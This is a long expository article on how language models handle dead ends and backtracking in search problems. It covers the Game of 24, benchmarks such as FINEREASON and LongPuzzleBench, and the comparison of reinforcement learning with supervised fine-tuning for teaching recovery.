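# Training language models on unsolvable problems to teach dead-end detection and backtracking

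## Search, dead ends and backtracking in written reasoning

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, choosing each token based on everything written so far. When it works on a puzzle or a mathematical problem, it can reach a point from which no continuation succeeds. A competent solver would notice this, return to an earlier point and try something else, but language models often carry on. One proposed remedy is to train them on problems that have no solution, and on partial solutions that cannot be completed, so that they learn to recognise a dead end and leave it. This proposal takes ideas and vocabulary from the study of search in computer science.

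### Reasoning one step at a time

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o and Claude never gave the correct value of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π when they answered immediately. A model that works step by step can factor the denominator into x(x − 1)(x + 1), cancel, and arrive at (x + 1)/x − 1/x, which is 1 whatever x is.

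Writing out the steps lets a model use more computation to reach an answer, but every step becomes part of the text on which the next step depends, and the model cannot erase a bad one. To backtrack, it has to write that it is abandoning a line of reasoning and then resume from an earlier point, with the failed attempt still in the text. Some systems use an outside program to remove the failed attempt.

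### The search tree

Problem solving is easier to analyse as a tree. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from 1950s work on human problem solving. Each point in the tree is a state, which consists of the problem and the steps taken so far, such as a half-filled Sudoku grid. Each branch is a possible next step. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes. At a dead end, it returns to the parent, the state one step earlier, and takes the next untried branch. Once every branch from a state has failed, it goes back another level. On a finite tree, this procedure either finds a solution or runs out of branches, which proves that there is none.

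The Game of 24 is a convenient example. The player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Each move replaces two numbers with the result of one operation on them, so a game lasts three moves. There are at most 3,888 sequences of moves, and a computer can try them all in a moment.

When the goal is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, adding the two 3s is a legal move that leaves 6, 8 and 8. These numbers look promising, but they can't make 24. The final move would have to combine one of them, either the 6 or an 8, with the result of combining the other two.

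| Number left until last | To reach 24, the other number must be | The remaining pair can make only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16, 32, −16, 3, 192 or 1/3 | from 6 and 8: 14, 2, −2, 48, 3/4 or 4/3 |
| 6 | 18, 30, −18, 4, 144 or 1/4 | from 8 and 8: 16, 0, 64 or 1 |

No needed number appears among the available ones in either row, so 6, 8, 8 is a dead end. The solver has to go back to 3, 3, 8, 8 and try a different first step. Dividing 8 by 3 leaves 8/3, 3 and 8. Then 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, which leaves 1/3 and 8, and 8 ÷ (1/3) = 24.

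The numbers 3, 3, 8, 8 allow fourteen different first moves, and the same check shows that only 8/3 keeps 24 within reach. Even 3 × 8, which equals 24, fails because the other 3 and 8 must also be used. Early mistakes of this kind are common. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a hundred of the harder games, around 60% of its chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step.

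### Broken rules and hidden dead ends

Suppose a solver writes 3 × 8 = 24 and stops, leaving a 3 and an 8 unused. This breaks a rule, and the solver can find the error by rereading the written steps. If the solver instead reaches 6, 8, 8, every step so far is legal, so rereading reveals no error. The solver can detect the problem only by checking what the remaining moves could produce.

*FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of puzzle tests for language models, combines both kinds of inspection in a task called state checking, in which the model judges whether a given state can still lead to a solution. A state counts as solvable if at least one solution exists below it in the tree. In Sudoku, the model can find a row with two 1s by looking back, but it must look ahead to recognize that a grid without duplicates cannot be completed. Chen and colleagues consider looking ahead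 the harder part of the task.

Shortcuts can replace some of the looking ahead. Yao and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to grade each state of the Game of 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The grades relied partly on a few quick trials and partly on common sense, such as that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. Judging by size doesn't help with 6, 8 and 8, which are neither too small nor too large.

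### Unsolvable, stuck, or too hard

In the Game of 24, the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 are an unsolvable problem because the largest value they can make is 4. The starting state is already a dead end, and the right response is to say so. The state 6, 8, 8, reached from 3, 3, 8, 8, is a dead end inside a solvable problem. The right response there is to go back, and it would be a mistake to declare the whole game unsolvable.

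A problem can also be solvable but too hard for a particular model. The game 3, 3, 8, 8 has a solution that requires fractions, so a model that tries only whole numbers will always fail. An observer who saw only those failures could not tell this game from 1, 1, 1, 1, which has no solution. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, therefore treat whether a problem has a solution and whether the model can find it as independent questions. They want a model to label contradictory problems unsolvable, and to abstain (decline to answer) when a problem is solvable but beyond its ability. In their view, current models tend to mistake unsolvability for difficulty and produce an answer anyway.

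In the Game of 24, a program can determine whether a set of numbers is solvable. Peng and colleagues label a set unsolvable only after enumerating every possible expression in exact fractions. Exact fractions matter for 3, 3, 8, 8, which is solvable because 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 8/3 and gives a result slightly below 24, so a program that checks for exactly 24 would wrongly label the set unsolvable.

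### Four steps of recovery

To get out of a dead end, a solver must notice it, choose where to return to, remember what failed, and continue differently. It can go wrong at any of these steps.

A model may detect a wrong step only after taking more steps. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) builds a path-finding task around this difficulty. The task shows the model only the exits from its current position, so a legal move can prove wrong several moves later.

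A solver that notices a dead end late may have to go back more than one step. It should return to the latest state that can still lead to a solution. Suppose a solver trying to make 24 from 3, 3, 8, 8 has reached 6, 8, 8, doesn't notice that this is a dead end, and adds the 8s. That leaves 6 and 16, which can't make 24 either. Going back one step only returns it to 6, 8, 8, so it has to go back to the start. Going back too far is also a mistake. A solver that has found 8/3 and then adds 3 to it should return to 8/3, 3, 8, because starting over would discard the only one of fourteen possible first moves that can lead to a solution. Beresnev and colleagues take this standard from a theory by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, in which a learner must return to the longest part of its reasoning that can still be completed.

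After a dead end, plain depth-first search always returns to the parent state, so it would try all ten possible moves from 6, 8, 8 before giving up on that state. Better methods have long existed for puzzles with explicit rules. *Backjump-based Backtracking for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Dechter and Frost) surveys techniques that analyse a failed path to identify which earlier choice caused the failure. Backjumping uses this analysis to skip back several levels at once, and constraint recording stores the cause so that the search can avoid it later.

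A language model also has to keep track of what failed. If an outside program deletes the failed branch, the model has the same text as before and the same probabilities for what to write next, so it may well add 3 and 3 again. Beresnev and colleagues insert a short note about the abandoned branch for this reason. If the failed branch stays in the text, it serves as the record, though the model still has to use it.

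After a solver backtracks, its next attempt can also fail. Once a solver of 3, 3, 8, 8 has ruled out 3 + 3, twelve of the thirteen remaining first moves are dead ends, including 8 + 8. Chen and colleagues test the ability to choose the next move from a state, whether forward or back, separately from state checking, and call it state transition.

### Two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that already writes fluent text and trains it further to reproduce example outputs. It raises the probability of each token in an example given the text before it, by minimising the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over the examples. The model is therefore directly trained only on states that occur in the examples. A clean worked solution of 3, 3, 8, 8 contains 8/3, then 1/3, then 24, but it doesn't include the state 6, 8, 8 or show how to backtrack from it.

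Reinforcement learning with a verifier begins with the model's own attempts. The model writes several solutions, a verifier (here, a program that checks whether the expression is legal and equals 24) gives each a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the experiments in this field use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

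score of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one attempt in four succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failures less probable, with a limit on how much a single update can change the model.

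This is a crude way to teach recovery. *FIPO* (2026) points out that every token in an attempt receives the same score, whatever it contributed. Suppose the successful attempt opened with 3 + 3, went back and then found 8/3. The wasted opening still receives +1.73. If a different attempt abandons 3 + 3 at the right moment but makes an arithmetic error later, its decision to turn back receives −0.58.

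A second difficulty is that when all attempts in a group get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *RePO* (2025) describes this weakness of GRPO for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. It also affects unsolvable problems. If the verifier rewards only expressions equal to 24, every attempt at 1, 1, 1, 1 earns 0, so adding such problems to the training set teaches the model nothing unless the verifier also rewards a correct answer of "unsolvable".

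### The missing signal

The case for training on unsolvable problems rests on a gap in ordinary training data. Most text records the outcome of a decision but not the process, as Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) observed in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, so models rarely get examples of useful mistakes or of recovery from them. Xiang and colleagues give the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution is a few sentences long and easy to find online, but almost nothing is written about the standard tools that most contestants tried without success. Peng and colleagues see a similar gap at the level of whole problems, since collections of reasoning tasks consist mainly of solvable ones. The hypothesis is that unsolvable examples would supply the missing training signal.

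Training on unsolvable problems is appealing for backtracking because a dead end midway is itself an unsolvable problem. The state 6, 8, 8 is a three-number game with no answer, and a model that has learned to judge whole games might judge this one too. But the transfer is far from guaranteed. Asking a model whether a problem has a solution prompts it to check, and it gets no such prompt halfway through a calculation. Also, the model's work on 1, 1, 1, 1 is done once it judges the game unsolvable, whereas at 6, 8, 8 that judgment is only the first of the four steps.

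*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) gives the hypothesis some mathematical support and its main qualification. It studies a very simple model that searches for a target in a graph with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K links, and each link consists of L parallel paths. A walker trying to leave a wrong branch keeps reaching points where L paths lead back in and one leads out. Supervised fine-tuning on shortest routes leaves the choices made on the way out unchanged, because shortest routes contain no retreats. Wei and Kim proved that the resulting model needs time proportional to W × L^K, compared with W × K for a model trained by reinforcement learning. With five parallel paths and ten links, the factor per branch is nearly ten million for the fine-tuned model and ten for the one trained by reinforcement learning.

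But the reinforcement learning in this proof used only targets that the model could reach. The dead ends came from the model's own wrong turns, and a reward for reaching the target, minus a penalty for length, was enough to teach it to backtrack. Wei and Kim also showed that supervised fine-tuning on the trained model's routes, including detours, teaches backtracking, so the problem is the use of examples without detours more than imitation itself. *BODHI* (2026) reported similar evidence from real language models, which were placed in maze positions where only reversing the last move could lead to the goal. SmolLM3-3B gave that move an average probability of 0.169 after reinforcement learning with a verifier, against 0.065 after distillation (training on another model's outputs). For Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.154 and 0.007.

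Reinforcement learning on solvable problems already gives models some practice with dead ends. To show that unsolvable problems add anything, an experiment has to compare them with this training, because clean worked solutions are a much weaker baseline.

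## How often models fail to backtrack, and how this is measured

The case for training on dead ends rests on the assumption that models handle them badly. A stronger claim is that failures to backtrack account for most of the errors reasoning models make. Most of the numbers cited for this claim come from two benchmarks, FINEREASON, which tests state checking and state transition, and LongReasonArena, in which models work through algorithms step by step. Both show real weaknesses, but "backtracking failure" means something different in each, and neither measures how many wrong answers would have been right if the model had backtracked soon enough.

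### Judging a state when asked

Chen and colleagues built their tests from Sudoku, the Game of 24, graph colouring and logic grid puzzles. In graph colouring, the solver assigns colours from a limited set to the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In a logic grid puzzle, the solver fills in a table from written clues, such as clues about who bought which cake at what price. A program explored each puzzle's tree of moves and recorded which states could still lead to a solution. They then drew 500 states from each type of puzzle. Half were dead ends, except in the logic grid puzzles, where 406 of the 500 were.

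For state checking, the model reads the rules, the current state and one next state that leads nowhere, and answers "solvable" or "unsolvable". For state transition, it chooses the next move. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were the two models in the study trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

| Puzzle | State checking, o1 | State checking, Gemini | State transition, o1 | State transition, Gemini |
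|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 81.0 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 48.8 |
| Graph colouring | 94.6 | 92.6 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Game of 24 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 86.6 | 48.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 88.8 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 51.4 |

The state-checking scores for grid puzzles are less impressive than they look, because 406 of the 500 states were dead ends and a model that always answered "unsolvable" would have scored 81.2%. The published error rates imply that o1 wrongly answered "unsolvable" for about 31 of the 94 grids that could still be completed.

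The most quoted figures come from a Sudoku test with 250 solvable grids and 250 dead ends. o1 identified 73.2% of the dead ends, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, identified 6.4%. GPT-4o called only about 20 of the 500 grids unsolvable, so it was close to answering "solvable" by default. A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, for example, identified 87.2% of the dead ends, more than o1, but it also called about 120 of the solvable grids unsolvable, compared with about 28 for o1. In a real search, each of those false alarms would mean abandoning a branch that contained a solution.

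The figures also depend heavily on the puzzle. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o caught 95.6% of dead ends and more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting about 76 of the 250 solvable states. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to depth, since a Game of 24 ends in three moves, while a Sudoku grid can look solvable for dozens. They concluded that general-purpose models tend to assume a state is solvable when they can't check it.

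They also reviewed o1's state-checking mistakes by hand. The most common was misreading the information in the puzzle. In one case, o1 assigned Joey the $125 cake despite a clue that his cake and the $125 cake were different. Failing to explore alternatives was a less common mistake.

### Going back when told to

In the state-transition task, Chen and colleagues show the model a state and the states that led to it, each labeled solvable or unsolvable. The right answer is to move to a new solvable state if the current one is solvable, and to undo the last move if it isn't. The labels keep errors in judging solvability from affecting the measurement, but they also limit the task to testing whether a model backtracks when told it is at a dead end, not whether it can detect one.

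The models often failed to backtrack. On Sudoku, most of them did much worse from unsolvable states than from solvable ones, and the most frequent error for every model was what Chen and colleagues call backtracking failure, in which the answer was not the parent state.

That definition is strict because it accepts only a return to the immediately preceding state. If the solver has gone from 3, 3, 8, 8 to 6, 8, 8 and learns that 6, 8, 8 is unsolvable, the only correct reply is 3, 3, 8, 8. A reply of 8/3, 3, 8 counts as an error because it combines two moves, going back and then making the only move that can still lead to 24. If the solver has gone a step further, to 6, 16, the only correct reply is 6, 8, 8, which is also a dead end. Jumping straight to 3, 3, 8, 8 counts as a backtracking failure, even though that is the latest state from which the game can be won.

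In the Sudoku test, models sometimes jumped back more than one level or landed on a wrong state. For o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the second most common error was to go back and immediately try a different move. Chen and colleagues correctly count this as a failure to follow instructions, although a solver working alone would be right to do it.

Scores on this task can differ widely from scores on whole puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the version without extended reasoning, solved 83.7% of complete games of 24 but chose the right transition only 54.6% of the time. In contrast, o1 solved 54.1% of games and chose the right transition 86.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues see such mismatches as a reason to distrust scores on whole puzzles. The mismatches are equally a reason not to treat the transition score as a measure of how well a model searches.

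All of these models date from 2024, several generations ago, and the ranking of errors is for Sudoku alone. The results show only that models of that period often failed to undo exactly one move, even when they had identified the current state as hopeless.

### Errors in long searches

The larger number comes from *LONGREASONARENA* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). The benchmark gives a model a problem from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, along with a concrete input. The model has to work out the output in text, without running any code. Difficulty depends on how many lines of code a program executes to solve the same problem. Level 1 covers 100 to 10,000 lines, Level 2 up to 100,000 and Level 3 up to a million. At an estimated ten tokens or more per line, the levels call for roughly a thousand, a hundred thousand and a million tokens of reasoning.

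GPT-5 answered 84.2% of Level 1 problems correctly, 48.3% of Level 2 and 27.8% of Level 3. At its high reasoning setting, it answered 33.6% of Level 3 correctly. The test was partly built to be hard for this model, since Ding and colleagues discarded every problem for which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved five out of five Level 3 inputs. Seven computer science students tried 20 of the Level 1 questions and got 75% right. They were allowed to use tools but not to run a full solution.

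The researchers used Word Search to look more closely at backtracking. The model gets a grid of letters and a word, and must trace the word through neighbouring cells without using any cell twice. This requires depth-first search but no arithmetic. As the researchers lengthened the word while keeping the grid the same size, the accuracy of QwQ, an open reasoning model from 2025, fell almost linearly. By 20 letters, it rarely succeeded.

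QwQ did backtrack in these searches, but it then repeated paths it had already tried. In one example it kept starting from the same square, following the same few cells and getting stuck in the same places. On average it found only 4.9 distinct partial paths per puzzle. Of the four steps of recovery, QwQ detected the dead end and went back, but failed either to keep track of what it had tried or to continue differently. A model can have this problem and still pass FINEREASON's transition test, or fail the test without having the problem.

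Ding and colleagues then used GPT-5 to review QwQ's reasoning for every wrong final answer in the benchmark. GPT-5 found backtracking failures in 89.2% of these cases and retrieval failures in 71.1%. A retrieval failure means the model forgot or misread something earlier in the text.

The two shares add up to 160.3%, so at least 60.3% of the wrong answers contained both. This overlap makes it hard to tell which came first. A model that rechecks an old path may be bad at choosing new ones, or it may have failed to track which paths it had already tried.

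The definition of a backtracking failure is also very broad. It covers both getting stuck on one piece of reasoning and failing to explore the alternatives adequately. Almost any wrong answer to a search problem fits the second description, because the right answer was among the alternatives. Judging by QwQ's scores, more than four-fifths of its wrong answers were at Levels 2 and 3, where working through every step would take at least 100,000 tokens, but Ding and colleagues capped its output at about 32,000. Its exploration at those levels was almost certain to be incomplete, however good it was at backtracking. Raising the cap would not have been enough to fix this, though. When the researchers raised it from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy at each level changed by at most 0.3 points.

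Ding and colleagues deliberately drew extra inputs for problems that involve backtracking or memory. This is sensible for a test of these skills, but it means the mix of errors also partly reflects the mix of problems.

Most important, GPT-5 did not apply the same two labels to QwQ's correct answers. If 80% of those also contained a backtracking failure, the 89.2% figure would be weak evidence about why the others went wrong. The study compares failed and successful attempts only on a narrower behaviour. On Level 1 problems, GPT-5 counted how often QwQ swung between wrong results without making progress, and found 1.03 such episodes per failed attempt against 0.2 per successful one. This is better evidence that the behaviour accompanies failure. But failed attempts were also much longer, which left more room for such episodes, and a model that is already failing for some other reason will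 tend to swing between wrong results.

### Comparing wrong answers with right ones

In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 11,718 reasoning traces, the text a model writes on the way to its answer, from Qwen3-8B working on logic grid puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning problems. A language model translated each step into a standard form. Ordinary programs then rebuilt the search tree and checked whether a solution was still reachable from each state.

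In 82% of its attempts at the Game of 24, Qwen3-8B continued from an option it had already rejected. Across the three tasks combined, however, attempts with this behaviour were less likely to end in a wrong answer than other attempts of the same length at the same task (odds ratio 0.66, where 1 means no difference). For abandoning a branch that could still have succeeded, the ratio was 1.07, which is indistinguishable from 1. Deriving something that the established facts did not permit was much more strongly associated with wrong answers, with a ratio of 2.90.

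The result for abandoned branches is weaker than it looks, because human experts confirmed only 32% of the steps the system flagged as this kind of error, and labels this noisy push any ratio towards 1. The experts agreed with the system on 78% of unsupported deductions.

These ratios leave out attempts that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which are the ones dead ends harm most. In the logic grid puzzles, unfinished attempts spent 58% of their tokens on work that was otherwise fine but was done in states that could no longer lead to a solution, compared with 25% for finished attempts. The gap was smaller in the Game of 24 (46% against 32%) and in planning (65% against 50%). Return visits to dead regions accounted for only about a sixth of the tokens spent there, so Qwen3-8B wasted more tokens by staying too long in a dead branch the first time than by going back to it. Li and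 colleagues also estimated that deleting all the repetitions and other flagged errors from the unfinished attempts would have left only about 2% of them with enough tokens to finish.

Planting an error and watching what happens can get closer to the causes of failure. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek V3.2 on two grid puzzles, Bridges and Undead. First, another model labeled 455 failed traces from five types of puzzle. The most common label was giving up, at 76%, which is clearly a result of failure. Repeating the same reasoning appeared in 33% of the traces, persisting with a wrong configuration in 32%, and breaking a rule of the puzzle in 4%.

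Maniparambil and colleagues then gave the model the first part of a solution, sometimes with an error inserted, and asked it to continue. When they replaced the correct opening with a wrong line of play that did not yet break any obvious rule, accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead. A single rule violation lowered accuracy by 10.6 and 11.3 points, respectively. Adding two failed attempts, each followed by backtracking, made no measurable difference. They concluded that how often an error occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

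The wrong opening is the closest thing in these studies to a direct test of recovery, since it puts the model on a hidden losing path with no warning label. The harmless excursions ended with the model back on a good path, so they show that a record of failed attempts does not confuse DeepSeek V3.2, but not that it would have got out of such a loop unaided.

### Tasks with no solution at all

Declaring a whole problem unsolvable is a separate skill, and the lowest scores for it come from an October 2026 planning study, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026). The study used 50 tasks written in plain language, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and checked every action against a formal model of the task. Ten tasks had no solution. In a delivery task, for instance, the only truck in the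 destination city was removed. The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

Models flagged the task as unsolvable in 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. Only 120 of the runs involved agents acting step by step, and these agents flagged 10. In the other 240, the model wrote a complete plan in answer to a prompt, and it flagged 22. The runs are not fully independent, because they consist of the same ten tasks attempted in 36 different set-ups. One task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball, accounted for 13 of the 22 detections in written plans.

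About nine in ten of the agents' misses ended with an illegal action, which stopped the run immediately. These agents could not discover by trial that the goal was out of reach, so they failed to check the rules as much as they failed to recognise an unsolvable task. In the 1,440 runs with solvable tasks, the models wrongly claimed unsolvability only once, but they hardly ever made that claim on any task, much as GPT-4o hardly ever called a Sudoku grid unsolvable.

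Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, deliberately leaving out models trained for long reasoning. Their best set-up solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks. Newer models do much better at this kind of planning. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains that the earlier study also used, block stacking and moving balls with a gripper.

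Newer models also do far better on problems without a solution. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested eleven model set-ups on 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, 256 of them infeasible. Many of these were infeasible by a small margin. For example, a task might require 187 units when only 186 were available. The paper reports both the infeasible problems that models failed to flag and the feasible ones they wrongly flagged, so readers can distinguish detection from a habit of answering "infeasible".

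| Model | Infeasible problems flagged (%) | Feasible problems wrongly called infeasible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking off | 64.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking on | 90.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6 | 0.8 |

The two rows for Qwen3.5-27B are the most useful comparison because they come from the same model. Without written reasoning, the model called nearly two-thirds of infeasible problems infeasible, but also two-fifths of feasible ones. With reasoning, it flagged more of the infeasible problems and almost none of the feasible ones. A test that reported only the first column would have missed most of that improvement. The comparison with the October planning study is much looser because the tasks, languages and models all differ.

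High scores may also depend on how the question is asked. Both studies explicitly gave models the option to answer that no solution exists. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), most models became much worse at detection when the prompt no longer included that option. Models that reach a dead end partway through a problem aren't given that option either.

### What "dominate" can mean

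Backtracking failures "dominate" QwQ's wrong answers on LongReasonArena if the word means that most of those answers (89.2%) contain at least one such failure, under a broad definition and with GPT-5 as the judge. This doesn't carry over to reasoning models in general. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) sorted 2,847 failed traces from twelve models by type of error, and revisiting explored states made up 11%. The most common error was losing track of the positions of elements. The two results come from different tasks and definitions, so neither 11% nor 89.2% can be treated as the true rate.

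The relative frequency of different errors also changes with how long a model reasons. In *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems that change state, search failures became less common as models reasoned for longer, while errors in applying the transition rules stayed about as common. The same model could therefore appear to fail mainly because of poor search at a low reasoning setting and mainly because of rule errors at a high one.

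A model can fail to leave a dead end only if it has entered one, and tasks vary in how often that happens. In one game in *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents reached a provably lost position in 173 of 439 attempts. The share of wrong answers that involve a dead end is therefore not the same measure as the share of dead ends that a model fails to leave, and only the second describes a skill that training could improve.

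No one has yet shown that most wrong answers would become right if models backtracked well. Showing this would require improving a model's backtracking without changing anything else. Maniparambil and colleagues tried to improve DeepSeek V3.2's play on Bridges by changing only the prompt, adding worked examples, instructions to plan and demonstrations of recovering from a mistake. Across 11 conditions, no prompt did significantly better than the ordinary one on hard puzzles. They concluded that prompting does not reliably bring out planning and backtracking, so it is still unknown how many more puzzles the model would solve if it backtracked well.

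## Why models miss dead ends

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these failures. Models may have learned from texts that show only successful paths. They may keep no reliable record of what they have tried. They may choose moves that make visible progress without accounting for the options those moves eliminate. When a move fails, they may treat the failure as an execution error even though the position is already unsolvable. All four can be true of the same model, but they call for different kinds of training.

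The best evidence comes from *LongPuzzleBench*, which tested recent models in September 2026. It also put models into provably lost positions, changed one thing at a time and compared the results, whereas most studies of dead ends only observe what models do.

### How a legal move can lose a level

In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. Pushing a box into an unmarked corner is legal but usually makes the level impossible. *Lost in the Grid* (2026), a test for models that read images, therefore runs a solver after every push to check whether the level can still be solved.

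*LongPuzzleBench* contains six puzzle games, which models play by looking at screenshots and clicking or dragging. Its 114 levels are grouped into 16 objectives, each covering one game at one difficulty, and models get an hour for each objective. In two of the games, a legal move can make a level unsolvable, and the game gives no warning.

In Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place, and the player removes the boards by moving screws into free holes. A move can open up a hole if it releases a board, but otherwise it uses one up. Once no free hole is left, no screw can move and the level is lost. In Nut and Bolt, the player sorts coloured nuts until every bolt in use holds a full stack of one colour. A nut can go only onto an empty bolt or onto a nut of its own colour. A position in this game can be lost even when many legal moves remain.

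People get stuck in these games too. The one human player in the study solved all 16 objectives, but reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels. In Nut and Bolt, the player made a median of five moves, counting the one that made the board unwinnable, before undoing moves or restarting. A player can therefore reach dead ends and still play well, provided they learn from them.

The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 15 of the 16 objectives. This gave it an overall success rate of 91.7%, because the score weights the six games equally. It failed only the hard version of Bolt Unscrew, where it cleared three of eight levels. No model cleared more than four, even with permission to write code. The human cleared all eight, restarting 52 times.

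Most of the interventions used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall success rate was 71.1%. The researchers repeated some of them with two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below are therefore stronger evidence about these three models than about GPT-6 Astra.

### Progress that uses up options

On the first hard level of Bolt Unscrew, a typical failed attempt and a verified solution both remove four boards in their first three moves and have two free holes left. The solution's next move releases three more boards and opens a hole. The model instead fills the remaining holes and gets stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still in place. It followed this path in 10 of 12 retries.

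Across all the retries, models made 73 moves with only one free hole left, and 55 of those moves lost the level. The researchers conclude that models choose moves for their immediate effect and rarely for the options they leave open. But for 28 of the 55 fatal moves, the model had written that the move would release a board, so it had considered the consequences and got them wrong. The move alone doesn't show whether a model ignored the free holes or mispredicted which boards would fall, because either mistake can lose the level in the same way.

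Not knowing the rules explains only part of the problem. The games came without instructions, so the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card stating the rules of each game. With the card, it could state 88% of the rules correctly, up from 43%, but it completed only 60% of the levels, up from 50%. A player can know that every screw needs an empty hole and still not see that a particular move will fill the last hole without making progress.

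In Maze Paint, another of the six games, the player slides a ball around a maze to paint every cell, and can reach the last cells only by crossing painted ones, which makes no visible progress. In the last fifth of the maze, 15% of the valid moves in failed attempts painted anything new, compared with 50% in successful attempts, and 30% returned to an exact earlier state, compared with 6%. However, the failed attempts may just have been at harder levels. When the researchers replaced one wasteful move with the best available one, the number of completed levels barely changed (three and four out of 27), so no single bad move explains these failures.

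GPT-6 Astra did much better than the human on the hardest level of Nut and Bolt. It changed the stacks 65 times, compared with 431 for the human, and never broke up a finished stack. This fits the researchers' explanation, because finished stacks are visible progress, unlike free holes in Bolt Unscrew. But the comparison uses one human and very few runs, and the two games differ in other ways.

### Lost boards that look like missed clicks

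On a lost Bolt Unscrew board, every attempted move fails, and each failure looks the same as a badly aimed click. To find out how models interpret these failures, the researchers restored 24 lost boards and let GPT-5.6 Sol continue from each for five minutes. In one condition, the model received no hint. In another, a message stated that normal play could not complete the puzzle and that the model had to recover before making progress. In a third, the message also named the restart button.

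| Information given | Returned to a playable board (of 24) | Restarted promptly (of 24) | Blamed a failed click (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Board needs recovery | 23 | 22 | 3 |
| Board needs recovery, plus name of button | 22 | 22 | 5 |

Naming the restart button made no difference, so GPT-5.6 Sol could already restart but failed to recognize that it should. In seven of the eight recoveries without a hint, it had correctly written that the holes were full or that the screw had nowhere to go.

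The researchers also tested 12 boards that could still be solved, once without a hint and once with a message that the board was solvable. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the level in 19 of these 24 runs and never restarted, so it was not simply restarting whenever it could. But the researchers never told the model that a solvable board was lost, so the controls cannot show whether it checked the message against the board or just obeyed it. With the hint that a board was lost, the model did not have to detect the dead end itself, and the result shows that detection was the main obstacle to a restart.

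The size of the obstacle varied by model. In a smaller test with six lost boards per model, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered from none without a hint and from five with a hint. GPT-5.6 Sol went from two to five, and GPT-5.6 Terra from five to six. Terra needed almost no help, so language models don't inevitably blame the click.

Hints did not help in Nut and Bolt, however. The same three models never tried to recover in 27 runs that started from lost boards, whatever information they received. One possible reason is that a lost board in this game can still accept moves, so nothing immediately stops a model that ignores the message, though the study did not test this. But in the main evaluation, which covered more models and gave them up to an hour, 80 of the 83 Nut and Bolt attempts that reached a dead end finished with a restart or an undo.

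Results on other grid puzzles also suggest that being able to backtrack is not enough. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), researchers let models undo recent moves. Weaker models backtracked often and benefited, but stronger ones rarely did so. GPT-OSS 120B finished more puzzles with the undo option, but its accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

### Restarting without a new plan

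In the Bolt Unscrew test, recovery meant only returning to a playable position. Of the 45 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol recovered after a hint, 34 reached another dead end, typically about two minutes later. In 29 of those 34, the model removed more boards before getting stuck again, so the new attempt would have looked promising for a while.

None of the 153 runs that started from a dead end, across both games and all three models, completed the level. This figure exaggerates the problem, because even a good plan might not have finished in time. In the original test, no run contained more than 24 actions within the five-minute limit, and the verified solution to the first level takes 16 moves. The 34 new dead ends are better evidence of poor planning, because they usually occurred with more than two minutes left.

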